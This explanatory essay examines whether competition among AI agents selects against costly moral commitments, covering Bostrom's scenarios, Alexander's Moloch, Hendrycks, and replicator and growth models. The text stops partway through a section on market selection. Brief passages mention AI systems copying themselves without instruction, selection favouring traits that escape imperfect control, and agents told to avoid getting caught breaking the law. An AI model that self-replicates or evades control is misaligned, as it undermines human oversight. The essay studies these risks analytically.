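# Costly moral commitments as a competitive handicap among AI agents

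## The argument and its assumptions

An AI agent is a computer program, today usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal over many steps and acts on its own, for example by writing code, buying goods or answering customers. Agents that work for different owners compete for the same customers, money and computing power. Several writers have argued that in a world run by such agents moral behaviour would slowly disappear, because it puts the agents that practise it at a disadvantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom worked out an early version in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), mostly about "uploads", which are human minds copied into computers. Scott Alexander gave the argument its best-known form in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). He imagined any competition that offers contestants the chance to give up some other value for an edge, and wrote: "Those who take it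 prosper. Those who don't take it die out." The Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, uses that passage to define "Moloch", Alexander's name for such traps. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety applied the same reasoning to AI agents in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023).

### Two rival businesses

Suppose two AI agents keep the books for small shops in the same city. They have equal skill, charge the same prices and start with the same capital. The first agent gives a tenth of its earnings to famine relief. It turns away shopkeepers who want help hiding income from the tax office, though they pay well. It also uses some of its computing time to compose music that nobody has ordered. The second agent does none of this and spends everything it earns on more computing power, advertising and copies of itself.

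The first agent has costly commitments, which are lasting dispositions to spend resources on, or give up gains for, something other than its own growth. The second is a growth maximizer, an agent that values growth and resources for their own sake and spends everything on them. Suppose either business could grow by 10 percent a year, but the gifts, the refused clients and the music reduce the first one's growth to 8 percent. After fifty years, the first business is 47 times its original size and its rival is 117 times. The committed agent began with half of the two firms' combined capital and now holds less than 29 percent of it, though the growth maximizer never attacked it or stole from it.

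The three commitments handicap the first agent in different ways. Giving takes a fixed share of its income every year, so the agent loses both that money and whatever the money would have earned later.

Refusing a kind of deal puts an agent at a disadvantage only when a profitable deal of that kind comes along. Hendrycks imagines companies that give their agents side-constraints, meaning limits on how an agent may pursue its goal. One company writes "never break the law" and a less scrupulous one writes "don't get caught breaking the law". He expects the second company's agent to do better in general, even if it seldom breaks the law, because it has every option the first agent has and a few more. The size of the handicap depends on how often those extra options come up and how profitable they are.

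Bostrom was most concerned with handicaps like the working time an agent loses to music. His list of things people enjoy for their own sake includes humour, love, dancing, philosophy, sport and parenting. He calls agents that keep such interests, and keep consciousness, eudaemonic agents. Little of this is morality in the sense of how one treats others, but it belongs to the argument because a rival without these interests can keep working. Consciousness might itself be a handicap if unconscious systems could do the same work with fewer resources.

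### Share and selection

A type's share is the fraction of all agents, or of all resources, that belongs to it. Selection is a change in shares caused by some types surviving longer, growing faster or leaving more copies than others. Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, sets out the arithmetic in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026). Let x be a type's share, f its fitness (here, the factor by which it grows in one round) and F the population's average fitness. Before any changes in the agents themselves, the type's share in the next round is x · f / F.

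For the two bookkeepers, f is 1.08 for the committed agent and 1.10 for its rival, and F is 1.09 in the first year. The committed agent's share therefore falls from 50 percent to 50 × 1.08 / 1.09, or about 49.5 percent. Repeating this calculation with the new shares each year gives the result after fifty years.

Harris also derives a more general rule, the Price equation, which evolutionary biologists use to track the average of any trait. Let z be a trait, for example 1 for an agent that has the commitment and 0 for an agent that lacks it, so that the average of z is simply the share of committed agents. Then

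change in average z = Cov(f / F, z) + average of (z′ − z)

Cov, the covariance, is negative when agents with the commitment grow more slowly than agents without it. In the second term, z′ is the expected trait of an agent's descendants, and the average gives more weight to agents that grew more. This term covers any change in the trait between parent and copy, whether the copy drops its parent's commitment or acquires one its parent lacked. With perfect copying, the second term is zero and only selection remains.

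These formulas don't refer to what an agent wants or knows. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) emphasised this in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Their agents never learned how the market paid them or that they could go bankrupt, yet behaviour in the market still shifted from round to round.

Agents that do understand their position may respond by dropping a commitment, so the commitment can disappear even though the agent survives. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, described this pressure in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He said that once one group adopts a technology that gives it an advantage, the others must eventually adopt it too or lose their resources to the fitter group. If the bookkeeper stops giving to famine relief in order to keep its customers, it stays in business, but its giving ends as it would have if the firm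 had closed.

### Two ways to be outcompeted

Bostrom distinguishes two meanings of "outcompeted." In the usual biological case, one type gradually takes over another's resources until the other dies out. But eudaemonic agents might also survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the population and of the world's wealth keeps falling. The committed bookkeeper is in this second position, because it grows every year while its share shrinks.

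Bostrom counts the shrinking share as a disaster too, because of the lost opportunity. Space, sunlight and matter are finite, and he compares the fitness-maximizers to a fire that consumes what eudaemonic agents would otherwise have put to more meaningful use. Strict property rights would protect only what the eudaemonic agents already owned. These agents might still claim some new territory, but the faster-growing type would eventually reach the rest first. Bostrom also doubts that eudaemonic agents could keep their property in the long run against much stronger neighbours.

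Bostrom argues that the quantity to protect is the total resources eudaemonic agents hold, rather than their share of the whole. Property-owning robots with no feelings could lower that share and still do good on balance if they enlarged the economy so much that the eudaemonic agents ended up with more. On his account, a falling share is a loss when the winners take resources the losers could otherwise have had, but it need not be when the winners create new wealth and some of it reaches the losers.

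### Six assumptions

The inference that a moral commitment will disappear because it puts an agent at some disadvantage depends on six assumptions. If any one is false, the conclusion does not follow, at least for the agents and period concerned.

1. Agents differ in their commitments. If every bookkeeper in the city gave away a tenth of its earnings, the gifts would change nobody's share. Bostrom considers whether a society could simply keep growth maximizers from coming into existence, and thinks this could help only at the margins. A few in the original population would be enough, and he is sure that some people alive today would happily copy themselves and forgo leisure if it made them fitter.

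2. The differences persist, or pass to copies and successors. If commitments were reshuffled at random every year, last year's winners would leave no trace in this year's population. Harris shows how much can go wrong here. When AI systems design successors that may have little in common with themselves, average fitness need not rise and can even sink to zero. To prove that it climbs to the highest reachable level, he has to assume that fitness has an upper limit and that every system has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself.

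3. The commitment has a net cost. Gifts may win customers, and a refused deal may save a fine, so what counts is the cost left over after such returns. Bostrom asks whether play and display might survive as advertisements of hidden strength, as the peacock's tail does, and is sceptical, partly because an auditor could check an agent's qualities more cheaply. The timing of the cost matters as well. A goal maximizer, an agent that gathers resources in order to spend them later on some final end, could reinvest everything for fifty years and give it all away in the fifty-first. It would bear no handicap during the race.

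4. Competition is tight enough for the cost to matter. A firm with loyal customers and fat margins can give a tenth away and lose nobody. Room of this kind, to act below peak competitive performance without being eliminated, is called slack. Alexander counts excess resources among the things that hold his traps back, along with physical limits and coordination, and he argues that technology will weaken all of them. Extinction takes tighter competition than a falling share does: the committed bookkeeper's share falls even though nothing threatens its survival.

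5. There is time for the cost to add up. One year moved the bookkeeper's share by less than half a percentage point. Hendrycks stresses that the number of generations is what counts, so a process that takes biology many thousands of years could be quick among programs. Anticipation could make it quicker still. Bostrom notes that powers which expect to lose may cut back on eudaemonic activities long before any rival overruns them.

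6. Nobody changes the rules. A city could tax the growth maximizer and subsidize the giver until the two grew equally fast. Bostrom proposes almost exactly this, but he thinks it would fail if only one country did it, because the country would then be the committed agent among its own rivals. He concludes that only a singleton could do it, meaning a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level. Hendrycks, too, allows that unprecedented global coordination could stop the process. Control that is nearly complete might not be enough. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an account of a paper by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, any imperfect attempt to control how AI systems reproduce will select most strongly for the traits that help them escape it.

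Much of this argument predates AI. Hendrycks borrows three conditions for natural selection from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin: variation, retention (each generation resembles the last) and differences in how fast variants spread. The first two correspond to the assumptions that agents differ and that their differences persist. The third holds if moral commitments are a net disadvantage under tight competition, because agents without them then spread faster. Given enough time and fixed rules, this tendency determines the outcome.

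### Why AI agents might fit

Human businesses meet these conditions only loosely. A ruthless founder who opens a second office must hire a manager, who may be less ruthless. Founders retire, heirs have other interests, and nobody can copy a successful competitor's character into their own staff. A ruthless AI agent can run a second office with a copy of itself that is just as ruthless. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, working with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, argues that such abilities matter more than raw intelligence, since AIs "can be copied, distilled, merged, scaled, and evolved" in ways that people cannot. He is only 25 percent sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

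Copying would also be fast. Bostrom points out that a human child needs about 15 years to reach sexual maturity, while a copied mind is ready at once, so a population of uploads or AIs might double in days or less. Hendrycks imagines several generations of AI systems passing within minutes, and millions or billions within one human lifetime.

The third feature is that people, or the agents themselves, can edit an agent's goals. The owner of the bookkeeper that loses customers can delete the line that forbids tax evasion and restart the program that afternoon, without waiting for a chance mutation. More generally, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry say that AI systems could inherit acquired traits and improve by design. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes Darwinian evolution, which is selection among existing models or agents, from Lamarckian evolution, in which later models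 or agents inherit learned improvements, and an agent could use both.

Precise copying can also protect a commitment. Bostrom expects advanced agents to be able to check every copy against the original, which would rule out accidental changes. He is less confident that they could prevent changes that come from learning, from new abilities or from combining parts of different minds, and he suspects that only a completely static society could prevent them.

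The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry overstate how close present AI systems are to a dangerous Darwinian regime. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they point to experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, though they grant that this was not yet a result of evolution. Harris assumes in his model that people still decide which programs get computing power, and so still set each program's fitness.

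## The scenarios of Nick Bostrom and Scott Alexander

Bostrom and Alexander each argue from a scenario of how competition could unfold, and give reasons why one step would lead to the next. Neither measures how large the handicap would be. The claim in Bostrom's paper is more modest than Alexander's.

### The Panglossian view

Bostrom uses the term "Panglossian view", after the incurable optimist Dr Pangloss in Voltaire's *Candide*, for the belief that evolution, whether of genes, ideas or machines, will keep leading somewhere good. People may come to this view because evolution turned unconscious life into creatures with minds and language, and because technology has lengthened lives and raised incomes in the past few centuries.

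Bostrom objects that the past success may have been luck, and that the survivors would have trouble telling. Suppose life dies out before producing intelligent observers on 99.9 percent of the planets where it begins. Observers on the remaining planets would still look back on an unbroken record of success, just as people on Earth do. They would see this record whether life's chances were good or terrible, so it is no evidence that the chances were good. This reasoning applies only to the progress that had to happen before anyone could ask the question. It does not apply to longer lives and higher incomes since 1800, which Bostrom explains separately.

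He also argues that even if the rise of intelligence was nearly inevitable, nothing guarantees what comes next. He focuses on futures in which complexity keeps increasing while everything people care about disappears, setting aside sudden catastrophes and futures in which life becomes simpler.

Bostrom's argument against the Panglossian view doesn't require such a future to be likely. Confidence in a good outcome is unjustified if there is a plausible route to a bad one and nobody has a strong reason to rule it out. Bostrom says there is no strong reason for or against thinking that evolution will take such a route by default, and he recommends agnosticism, which a scenario can support.

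### The mindless outsourcers

In the first of Bostrom's two scenarios, some people upload themselves and make many copies. Meanwhile, researchers learn to isolate the parts of a mind, or modules, such as its skill with language or arithmetic, and to connect them to parts of other minds. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners and so earn more, which leads standards to spread.

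Uploads then start to outsource tasks they used to do themselves. An upload buys arithmetic from a specialist firm when its accounts are due and lets a professional module handle its language. Eventually it pays an executive module to scan its goals, manage its assets and make its personal decisions. Some uploads would rather keep their own faculties, and Bostrom compares them to people who enjoy knitting their own cardigans. These uploads work less efficiently than their rivals and lose ground over time.

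Whether this ends badly depends on how large the most efficient unit of thought is. A mathematics module might work well only with a language module tailored to it, and both might need an executive module tailored to them. The efficient unit would then be about the size of a human mind, and something like persons would survive. Bostrom sees no compelling reason to count on that. Human minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons, which can't be copied at will or linked by fast connections. Economists similarly ask why companies do some work in-house when they could buy it on the market. Bostrom points to that literature, which goes back to a 1937 paper by Ronald Coase, but he doesn't apply it.

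The other uncertain step concerns consciousness. People value corporations and states only as far as these institutions serve conscious beings, and they dissolve a company without feeling that they have killed anyone. They take the same view of things smaller than a mind, such as the brain tissue a neurosurgeon removes to treat epilepsy. If the economy came to consist entirely of unconscious units like these, larger or smaller than a person, it would be rich and intelligent but, in Bostrom's sense, uninhabited. He doesn't object to machines replacing biological humans, because he thinks a conscious mind on silicon matters as much as one made of neurons.

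He doesn't show that outsourcing would remove consciousness, though, and it might not. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who discussed these questions in a 2025 talk, thinks it is an open question whether every agent that can model itself and the world is conscious. If they all are, a competitive economy would contain plenty of consciousness.

### All work and no fun

Bostrom calls his other scenario "All-Work-And-No-Fun". Its workers are conscious, but the things they might have enjoyed for their own sake have become rare or disappeared. He imagines endless repetitive labour to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". The human taste for jokes, friendship and games helped people's ancestors survive and reproduce, but he sees no reason to be confident that it will help in a future economy.

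This scenario rests on fewer assumptions about minds than the outsourcer scenario. It requires only that agents could spend their leisure working and that the extra work would bring a net gain. The second condition often fails for human workers because they need rest to work well, but it would hold more widely for minds that don't need rest.

### Why plenty may not last

Both scenarios look far-fetched in a rich country today, where most people have some leisure and few go hungry. Bostrom answers that humans are in an evolutionary disequilibrium: their inherited desires no longer maximise the number of their descendants. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could. Few men do, because people evolved to desire sex and grow attached to children, and today those traits lead to small families.

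If technology and institutions stayed as they are, Bostrom expects that evolution would close the gap. People with a direct desire for many children, or a strong aversion to birth control, would leave more descendants until such preferences became common. Culture could spread these preferences faster than genes. His example is the Hutterites, a Christian sect that opposes birth control and averages nine children per woman. Bostrom (2009) wrote that if nothing else changed, "Malthus would eventually be vindicated." The economist Thomas Malthus held that higher wages lead workers to raise more surviving children, and that the larger population then pushes wages back down.

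Alexander discusses a similar group, the Quiverfull movement of Christians who try to have as many children as possible, and his figures show how weak this process can be among humans. The movement's supporters calculate that if they began as 2 percent of the population and had eight children per couple while everyone else had two, they would be half the population within three generations. But they also admit that 80 percent of very religious children leave the church as adults, though they expect to do better themselves. If they did no better, an average of only 1.6 of a couple's eight children would stay, too few to replace the two parents, and the movement would shrink unless it won converts.

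Copying would remove that protection, since an upload's copy starts with the same desires as the original. It would also remove the delay of pregnancy and childhood. Average income rises only while output grows faster than population, and Bostrom thinks output has done so for two centuries because people reproduce slowly and don't especially want to reproduce faster. Suppose an economy of uploads doubled its output every four weeks, far faster than any economy in history, while the uploads doubled their number every week. After four weeks, output would have doubled but the population would have grown 16-fold, so average income would have fallen to an eighth of its original level.

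Expansion into space would not help for long, because even at the speed of light the resources within reach would grow only as a power of time, while an unchecked population would grow exponentially. A welfare programme that promised every upload a minimum income and allowed unlimited copying would soon go bankrupt. Bostrom concludes that, without limits on copying, average income would fall until agents could no longer afford to copy themselves often. At that income, agents would have nothing to spare for unpaid activities such as music.

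However, some agents can be rich even when average income is at subsistence. *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group's guide to part of Bostrom's 2014 book, makes this point about biological humans, who should do quite well if they own some capital, keep most of it safe from theft and trickery, and do not multiply too fast. A participant in the discussion proposes making each lineage responsible for supporting its own copies, so that the poverty would fall on the lineages that copied most. Both ideas depend on secure property.

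### What *Superintelligence* changed

In the 2004 paper, the uploads decide for themselves to outsource. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an extract from his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) considers uploads, which he now calls emulations, as employees. He assumes that their employers could adjust their moods with the digital equivalent of drugs or neurosurgery. Owners of capital would choose whatever brought the highest return, so the workers would be given whichever mood was most productive.

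This makes present human happiness a poor guide. People around the world rate their happiness at an average of about 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4, which might suggest that moderate contentment is useful. But Bostrom argues that what was useful to hunter-gatherers on the African savanna may be useless to edited minds in virtual workplaces.

He then sketches two opposite possibilities for emulations. If joyful eagerness is the most productive state, they might work happily in virtual mountain palaces, without pain or illness. If an anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes works better, their lives might feel like running uphill on a treadmill, with the next break 49 years away and death arriving with it. He doesn't predict the second outcome, saying only that "we do not know that it is not" how things would be. The 2004 scenarios described empty or drab worlds, but the treadmill world would be bad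 in itself, and its inhabitants might wish they had never existed.

The book also describes a shorter route to an economy without consciousness. Engineers might build AI workers from scratch that were never conscious, without any market in mental modules. Pleasure and pain might also disappear if another system, such as an explicit numerical ranking of outcomes, proved better at motivating a complex agent. *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014) quotes Bostrom calling the result "a Disneyland with no children."

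The economist Robin Hanson, who has studied the likely economy of emulations in detail, disputes how bad their world would be. In remarks that *Superintelligence 18* reprints, he recalls that foragers criticised the culture of neighbouring farmers, and farmers criticised that of industrial societies. He thinks an emulation economy could contain far more creatures who consider their lives worth living, and he asks critics to study those lives from the inside before rejecting them. He grants that someone who does this and still rejects them may be right by their own values. Hanson and Bostrom disagree more about how to judge life transformed by competition than about whether competition would transform it.

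### Play and art as signals

Bostrom gives the most space to the objection that useless-looking behaviour is much older than modern plenty, so the disequilibrium cannot explain it. People already did many such things in the harsh conditions of the Pleistocene, and many animals also put on displays that use up a lot of resources. Biologists explain these displays as signals that are hard to fake. A sickly peacock cannot grow a magnificent tail, so the tail is good evidence of health. Agents in a future economy might also need to prove hidden strengths to partners and rivals, and art, humour or even consciousness might survive because it helped them do so. Bostrom finds this hard to rule out but gives three reasons for not relying on it.

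Many natural displays exist to attract mates, and agents that multiply by copying have no mates. This answers only part of the objection, because Bostrom's list also includes displays that advertise the quality of an animal's allies or its willingness to fight, and copying agents would still have allies and enemies.

His second reply, that inspection could replace costly display, is stronger. A bank deciding on a loan looks at statements and ownership certificates and cares little about the applicant's watch. Future agents might go further and let an auditing firm inspect them directly. An audit can work better than a peacock's tail because a reliable signal has to be hard to fake but need not be hard for an honest sender to produce. Checking a bank balance is easier than checking whether a partner would stay loyal under temptation, however, so costly display might remain useful for qualities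 like loyalty. Bostrom suggests in the later book that people may be cheerful partly because cheerfulness once advertised health and good standing. If so, good audits could also make happiness redundant.

The last reply is that the surviving displays might be worthless. Bostrom cites the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl people of the American Northwest, in which rival chiefs publicly destroyed great quantities of wealth. He also mentions gang violence and the pursuit of expensive fashions. According to the work he quotes on potlatches, however, other costly signals provide public goods that benefit the whole group. By that reasoning, the bookkeeper's gifts to famine relief could survive as advertising, but its private music could not, because nobody hears it.

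### *Meditations on Moloch*

Alexander published his essay on his blog, Slate Star Codex, in July 2014. He took Moloch, an ancient god to whom worshippers sacrificed children, from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and used him to represent the puzzle of why a system persists when everyone in it hates it.

One of Alexander's answers is a story about rats. A few rats reach an island full of food, where they live at leisure and compose art. Each has a dozen children, and within a couple of generations the island holds ten thousand rats, the most it can feed, so some of every later generation must die. One sect gives up art to spend more time looking for food, and a slightly smaller share of its members dies each generation. Eventually no rat makes art, and any sect that revives it dies out within a few generations. Sects that limit themselves to two children per couple or ration the nuts they eat also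 die out, while a sect that practices cannibalism takes over if this gives it an advantage.

The rats illustrate Alexander's general rule that competitors who sacrifice a value to gain an advantage displace those who don't. Once all the survivors have sacrificed it, their relative positions are about the same as before, but everyone is worse off. The process repeats until no one can find another value to sacrifice.

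Alexander applies the rule to fourteen cases, most of them more realistic than the rats. A factory owner would like to pay his garment workers more, but higher wages would raise his prices and cheaper rivals would bankrupt him. Families take a second job to outbid one another for houses near good schools. Large countries spend between 5 and 30 percent of their budgets on defence because their neighbours do. A cell in the body that puts its resources into copying itself outgrows the cells that cooperate. In the last four cases, which include education and science, competition is too weak to force people to give up what they value, but nobody inside the system has an incentive to fix it.

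These examples apply Bostrom's argument to the present, without uploads or AI. They also widen the range of what could be lost. Bostrom worried mainly about losing consciousness and leisure, whereas the factory owner gives up treating other people decently.

Alexander also asks why competition has not already stripped away all other values. Part of his answer is that competition often rewards serving people. He describes an Ethiopian coffee plantation that has to sell coffee Americans like and offer jobs Ethiopians will accept, even if its owners are ruthless. He then imagines changes that weaken these incentives: a new pesticide raises yields but makes customers ill without their knowing why, a baby boom leaves five applicants for every job, or a robot picks coffee more cheaply than any worker. In each case the plantation can gain by abandoning a value that competition used to make it respect.

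Physical limits are another protection. Slaves denied food and sleep soon produce less, which restrains their owners, but drugs or machines could remove that limit. *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012) had made a similar point about Bostrom's first scenario. It listed people's present inability to become mindless outsourcers among the limits at risk.

### What Alexander asserts

Alexander is more confident than his arguments allow. In *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland*, posted 17 days before the essay, he says he is "pretty sure" that brutal competition among agents able to edit minds necessarily removes whatever is not maximally productive, though he notes that Bostrom hedges on this. He then asserts what the end state would be like, says he is skipping the lengthy defences, and invites readers to challenge him. He also thinks a singleton is more likely than this kind of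 competition.

The rat story doesn't justify the word "necessarily". Alexander stipulates that artists die slightly more often than other rats, so their extinction follows from the set-up. He doesn't say how much more often they die or how many generations extinction takes, and he admits that real evolution is less harsh than the ideal case. In a market, how long a decent employer lasts depends on how much a decent wage adds to the price of a shirt and how many customers would leave over it. If the effect is very small, the employer may last for decades. Zvi Mowshowitz, another blogger, has similarly replied that real competition is rarely so perfect.

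Alexander's examples show that the mechanism operates in many places, but they don't show how often values lose out. He chose cases in which a value lost out or a system was stuck, and he didn't count competitions in which values survived.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* makes a different objection, that Alexander assumes people are wholly selfish and that niceness would triumph if they were only 95 percent selfish. This objection is strong where people can punish a cheat without losing much themselves, as when students shun classmates who cheat in exams. It doesn't help the artistic rats, who die because they gather less food, however the other rats feel about them.

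### Which traps an agreement could open

Carlsmith makes a deeper criticism in his 2025 talk. He thinks the essay fails to separate two problems that have different solutions. One is negative-sum competition, which leaves every participant worse off than an available agreement would. The other is a disadvantage built into good values, which would put them behind some rival even in a contest that wasted nothing.

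The two bookkeepers illustrate both scenarios. Suppose each would like to give a tenth of its earnings to famine relief, but stops giving for fear of losing ground to the other. Each ends up with the same share as before, but neither gives anything, which neither wanted. Both would welcome a binding agreement to give a tenth, and they lack only a way to trust or enforce it. If the second bookkeeper is instead a growth maximizer, the agreement would slow its growth and bring it nothing it values, so it would refuse to sign even if a court could enforce the terms. The first bookkeeper could try to buy its consent, but the payment would be a further handicap.

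Carlsmith is fairly hopeful that negative-sum competition can be ended, because every party has a reason to want it to end and better technology may make promises easier to trust. He sees little remedy for a built-in disadvantage except stopping some kinds of agent from arising or growing powerful, and he finds the amount of control this would take frightening in itself.

Bostrom had described both problems in 2004 without naming them. His example of negative-sum competition is a million people who all want eudaemonic agents to exist in the distant future. Each sees that one contribution will make no difference and spends the money on something else, so the agents disappear, although everyone would have preferred to pay into a common fund. The other problem is that he expects some people to forgo leisure happily in order to multiply, and they would gain nothing from such a fund.

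Alexander blurs the difference, which does his argument little harm because his final remedy, a singleton, would deal with both. The difference matters much more for treaties, laws and industry agreements. He does observe that coordination works only when those who coordinate have most of the force on their side. That is a condition for overpowering an opponent, whereas parties who all preferred the agreement would mainly need a way to make sure everyone kept to it.

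Only some of Alexander's examples are negative-sum. Arms races usually are, because if two rivals each cut their forces by half, neither gains an edge and both save money. The exception is a government that wants conquest or weapons for their own sake. Second incomes are also negative-sum, at least among families who would rather work less. The number of houses near good schools stays the same however much the families earn, so with one job each they would end up in the same homes.

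The garment factory case is less clear. Owners who want to pay more would welcome a minimum wage that applied to every factory, and an indifferent owner might not mind much if every rival's costs rose equally. But customers would pay more for their shirts, so whether the contest is negative-sum depends on whether they count as participants.

Cancer fits neither description neatly. Every cell loses when the patient dies, as in a negative-sum contest, but cells cannot make an agreement. The immune system protects the body by destroying the defectors, which is closer to Carlsmith's answer to a built-in disadvantage.

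In the rat story, one problem can turn into the other. The first generations all enjoy art and would gain from a rule that limited litters and kept some hours free. But in each generation, more rats come from families that care less about art. If they inherit that indifference, most rats will eventually have no reason to want the rule. Carlsmith describes a similar drift among more sophisticated agents, in which those that come to value power for its own sake gain an advantage over those that want it for some further purpose. The rats are therefore most likely to reach an agreement early, while most of them still care about art.

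## Growth models: what a small recurring cost does over time

A growth model can show how long a slightly handicapped type lasts, which Alexander's rat story leaves out. It uses the types' growth rates to calculate each type's share of the population at any later time.

### The replicator equation

Biologists and economists who study selection often use the replicator equation. A type's share rises or falls at a speed equal to the share itself multiplied by the gap between that type's fitness and the population's average fitness. In symbols, as *Replicator Dynamics* has it,

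dx_i/dt = x_i · (f_i − φ), where φ = x_1 · f_1 + x_2 · f_2 + …

Here x_i is the share of type i, dx_i/dt is its rate of change, f_i is the type's fitness and φ is the average fitness. Harris's rule is the discrete version, which updates shares one round at a time. Fitness in the continuous version is a growth rate such as 0.10, while Harris uses a growth factor such as 1.10.

Growth rates affect the shares only through the gap f_i − φ. If a recession cut every type's growth rate by the same amount, the shares would move as before. The equation therefore applies to Alexander's island, where the number of rats has stopped rising, as well as to an expanding economy.

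Now take two types of agent that each hold half of all resources. The growth maximizers grow by 10 percent a period. The committed agents earn just as much, but they spend a tenth of their gains on other people's welfare and so grow by 9 percent. Growth of 10 percent a period corresponds to a continuous rate of 0.0953 (the natural logarithm of 1.10) and growth of 9 percent to a rate of 0.0862, so the difference is 0.0091. With only two types, the equation for the committed share x reduces to

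dx/dt = −0.0091 · x · (1 − x)

The committed share falls fastest at the start, when x · (1 − x) is a quarter, dropping from 50 percent to about 49.8 in the first period. The product is small when either type is rare, so a few growth maximizers take a long time to become noticeable, and a few committed agents take a long time to disappear.

The ratio of the committed agents' resources to the growth maximizers' starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.09/1.10 each period, a decrease of about 0.9 percent. The committed agents' share of the total falls to 39 percent after 50 periods and 29 percent after 100. It reaches 10 percent, a ratio of 1 to 9, after ln 9 / 0.0091, or about 241 periods, and 1 percent, a ratio of 1 to 99, after about 504.

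The time needed is roughly inversely proportional to the cost. If the committed agents grew by 9.9 percent instead of 9, they would need about 2,400 periods to fall to a tenth of all resources. If they grew by only 5 percent, they would need 47. The time also depends on the starting shares. If growth maximizers began with one millionth of all resources, they would need about 1,500 periods to reach half, even if they grew a full percentage point faster. Bostrom is right that a few growth maximizers would be enough, but they would take much longer if they started out rare.

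By period 241 the committed agents own about a billion times what they started with, and the growth maximizers own about nine billion times. An economy growing by 3 percent a year would need nearly eight centuries to expand that much. If both types ran out of room to grow sooner and kept what they had, their shares would stop changing while the committed agents still held well over a tenth of the total. Selection would continue after that only if agents kept displacing one another, as the rats do.

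### From periods to years

A period could be a year or an hour. The calendar time differs accordingly:

| Length of a period | Committed share falls to 10% | Committed share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 241 years | 504 years |
| Month | 20 years | 42 years |
| Week | 4.6 years | 9.7 years |
| Day | 8 months | 17 months |
| Hour | 10 days | 21 days |

Uploads that double in number every week, as in Bostrom's scenario, would grow by 10 percent in slightly less than a day. Committed uploads that grew by only 9 percent in that time would fall to a 10 percent share in about 33 weeks.

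Faster growth speeds up the effect of a recurring cost only if the cost rises with growth. An agent that gives away a tenth of its profits loses more per year when its profits come faster. An agent that gives away 1 percent of its capital once a year loses the same share each year, however fast it grows. Against an otherwise identical rival, its share of their combined capital would take about 219 years to fall from half to a tenth, whether the two double every decade or every week.

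Occasional costs can do as much damage as steady ones. Suppose a committed agent turns down a crooked deal once every twenty periods, and each deal would have added a fifth to its capital. Over those twenty periods, the loss is almost exactly the same as from growing by 9 percent per period instead of 10.

A one-off cost doesn't build up the way a recurring one does. Suppose the committed agents give away a tenth of everything they own at the start, then grow by 10 percent per period like their rivals. Their share drops from 50 percent to 47.4 and stays there because both sides grow at the same rate, although the absolute gap widens every period. If they instead lost one percentage point of growth every period, their share would fall below 47.4 percent after twelve periods and keep falling.

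This assumes that large and small holdings earn the same rate of return, but they may not. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) cites the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that America's largest university endowments earned unusually high returns between 1980 and 2010, with larger endowments earning more. Bigger funds can hire better managers and reach more kinds of investment. If the agents that had made the single gift earned 9.9 percent while their now larger rivals earned 10, the gift would keep reducing their share, although they would take about 2,300 periods to fall to a tenth.

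### Which traders a market favours

Economists call this process market selection. In 1953 Milton Friedman defended the assumption that firms maximize profits by arguing that competition eliminates the ones that don't. Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) had already argued, more carefully, that markets select firms by the profits they actually make, whatever reasoning or motive produced those profits. A firm only needs to do better than its actual rivals, not make the largest possible profit. As in a race, "the award goes to the relatively fastest", even if every runner is loafing.

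Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an onlooker might praise their foresight. If someone moved the petrol to another road, different travellers would seem wise, though none of them had changed course.

He also warned against treating long survival as proof of merit. In an example he took from the mathematician Émile Borel, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, each pair playing until the player who won the first toss loses the lead. At one toss a second for eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. So a generous firm's survival for a century doesn't show that generosity is cheap unless we also know how many generous firms started out.

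*Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) surveys the theorems that economists, including Blume and Easley, have since proved about investors. In a 1992 paper, the two described each trader by one rule for how much wealth to reinvest and another for dividing the investment among assets. They proved that if one trader's rules give its share of wealth a higher expected growth rate than everyone else's, that trader eventually owns everything. Such a trader reinvests at least as large a fraction of its wealth as any other and divides its bets according to the true probabilities.

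An agent's long-run growth depends on how its returns compound, not on their average. A gamble that multiplies an agent's wealth by 1.6 or by 0.5 with equal chances returns 5 percent on average. But an agent that repeatedly stakes everything on it will typically win about as often as it loses, and each pair of one win and one loss leaves it with 80 percent of what it had (1.6 × 0.5). This is why Blume and Easley reject the idea that overconfident traders must prosper because the extra risks they take bring higher average returns.

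Their 2006 paper deals with traders who look ahead and choose for themselves how much to save and what to buy. It assumes complete markets, in which traders can bet for or against any possible event, and a total supply of goods that stays within fixed limits. Each trader then has a survival index:

survival index = ln β − I

β is the trader's discount factor, the weight it gives to consumption one period from now relative to consumption today, so a patient trader has a β close to 1. In Blume and Easley's simplest example, each trader reinvests the fraction β of its wealth every period and consumes the rest. I measures how far the trader's beliefs are from the true probabilities, and it is zero for a trader whose beliefs are correct. Any trader whose index is lower than someone else's sees its consumption shrink towards zero in the long run.

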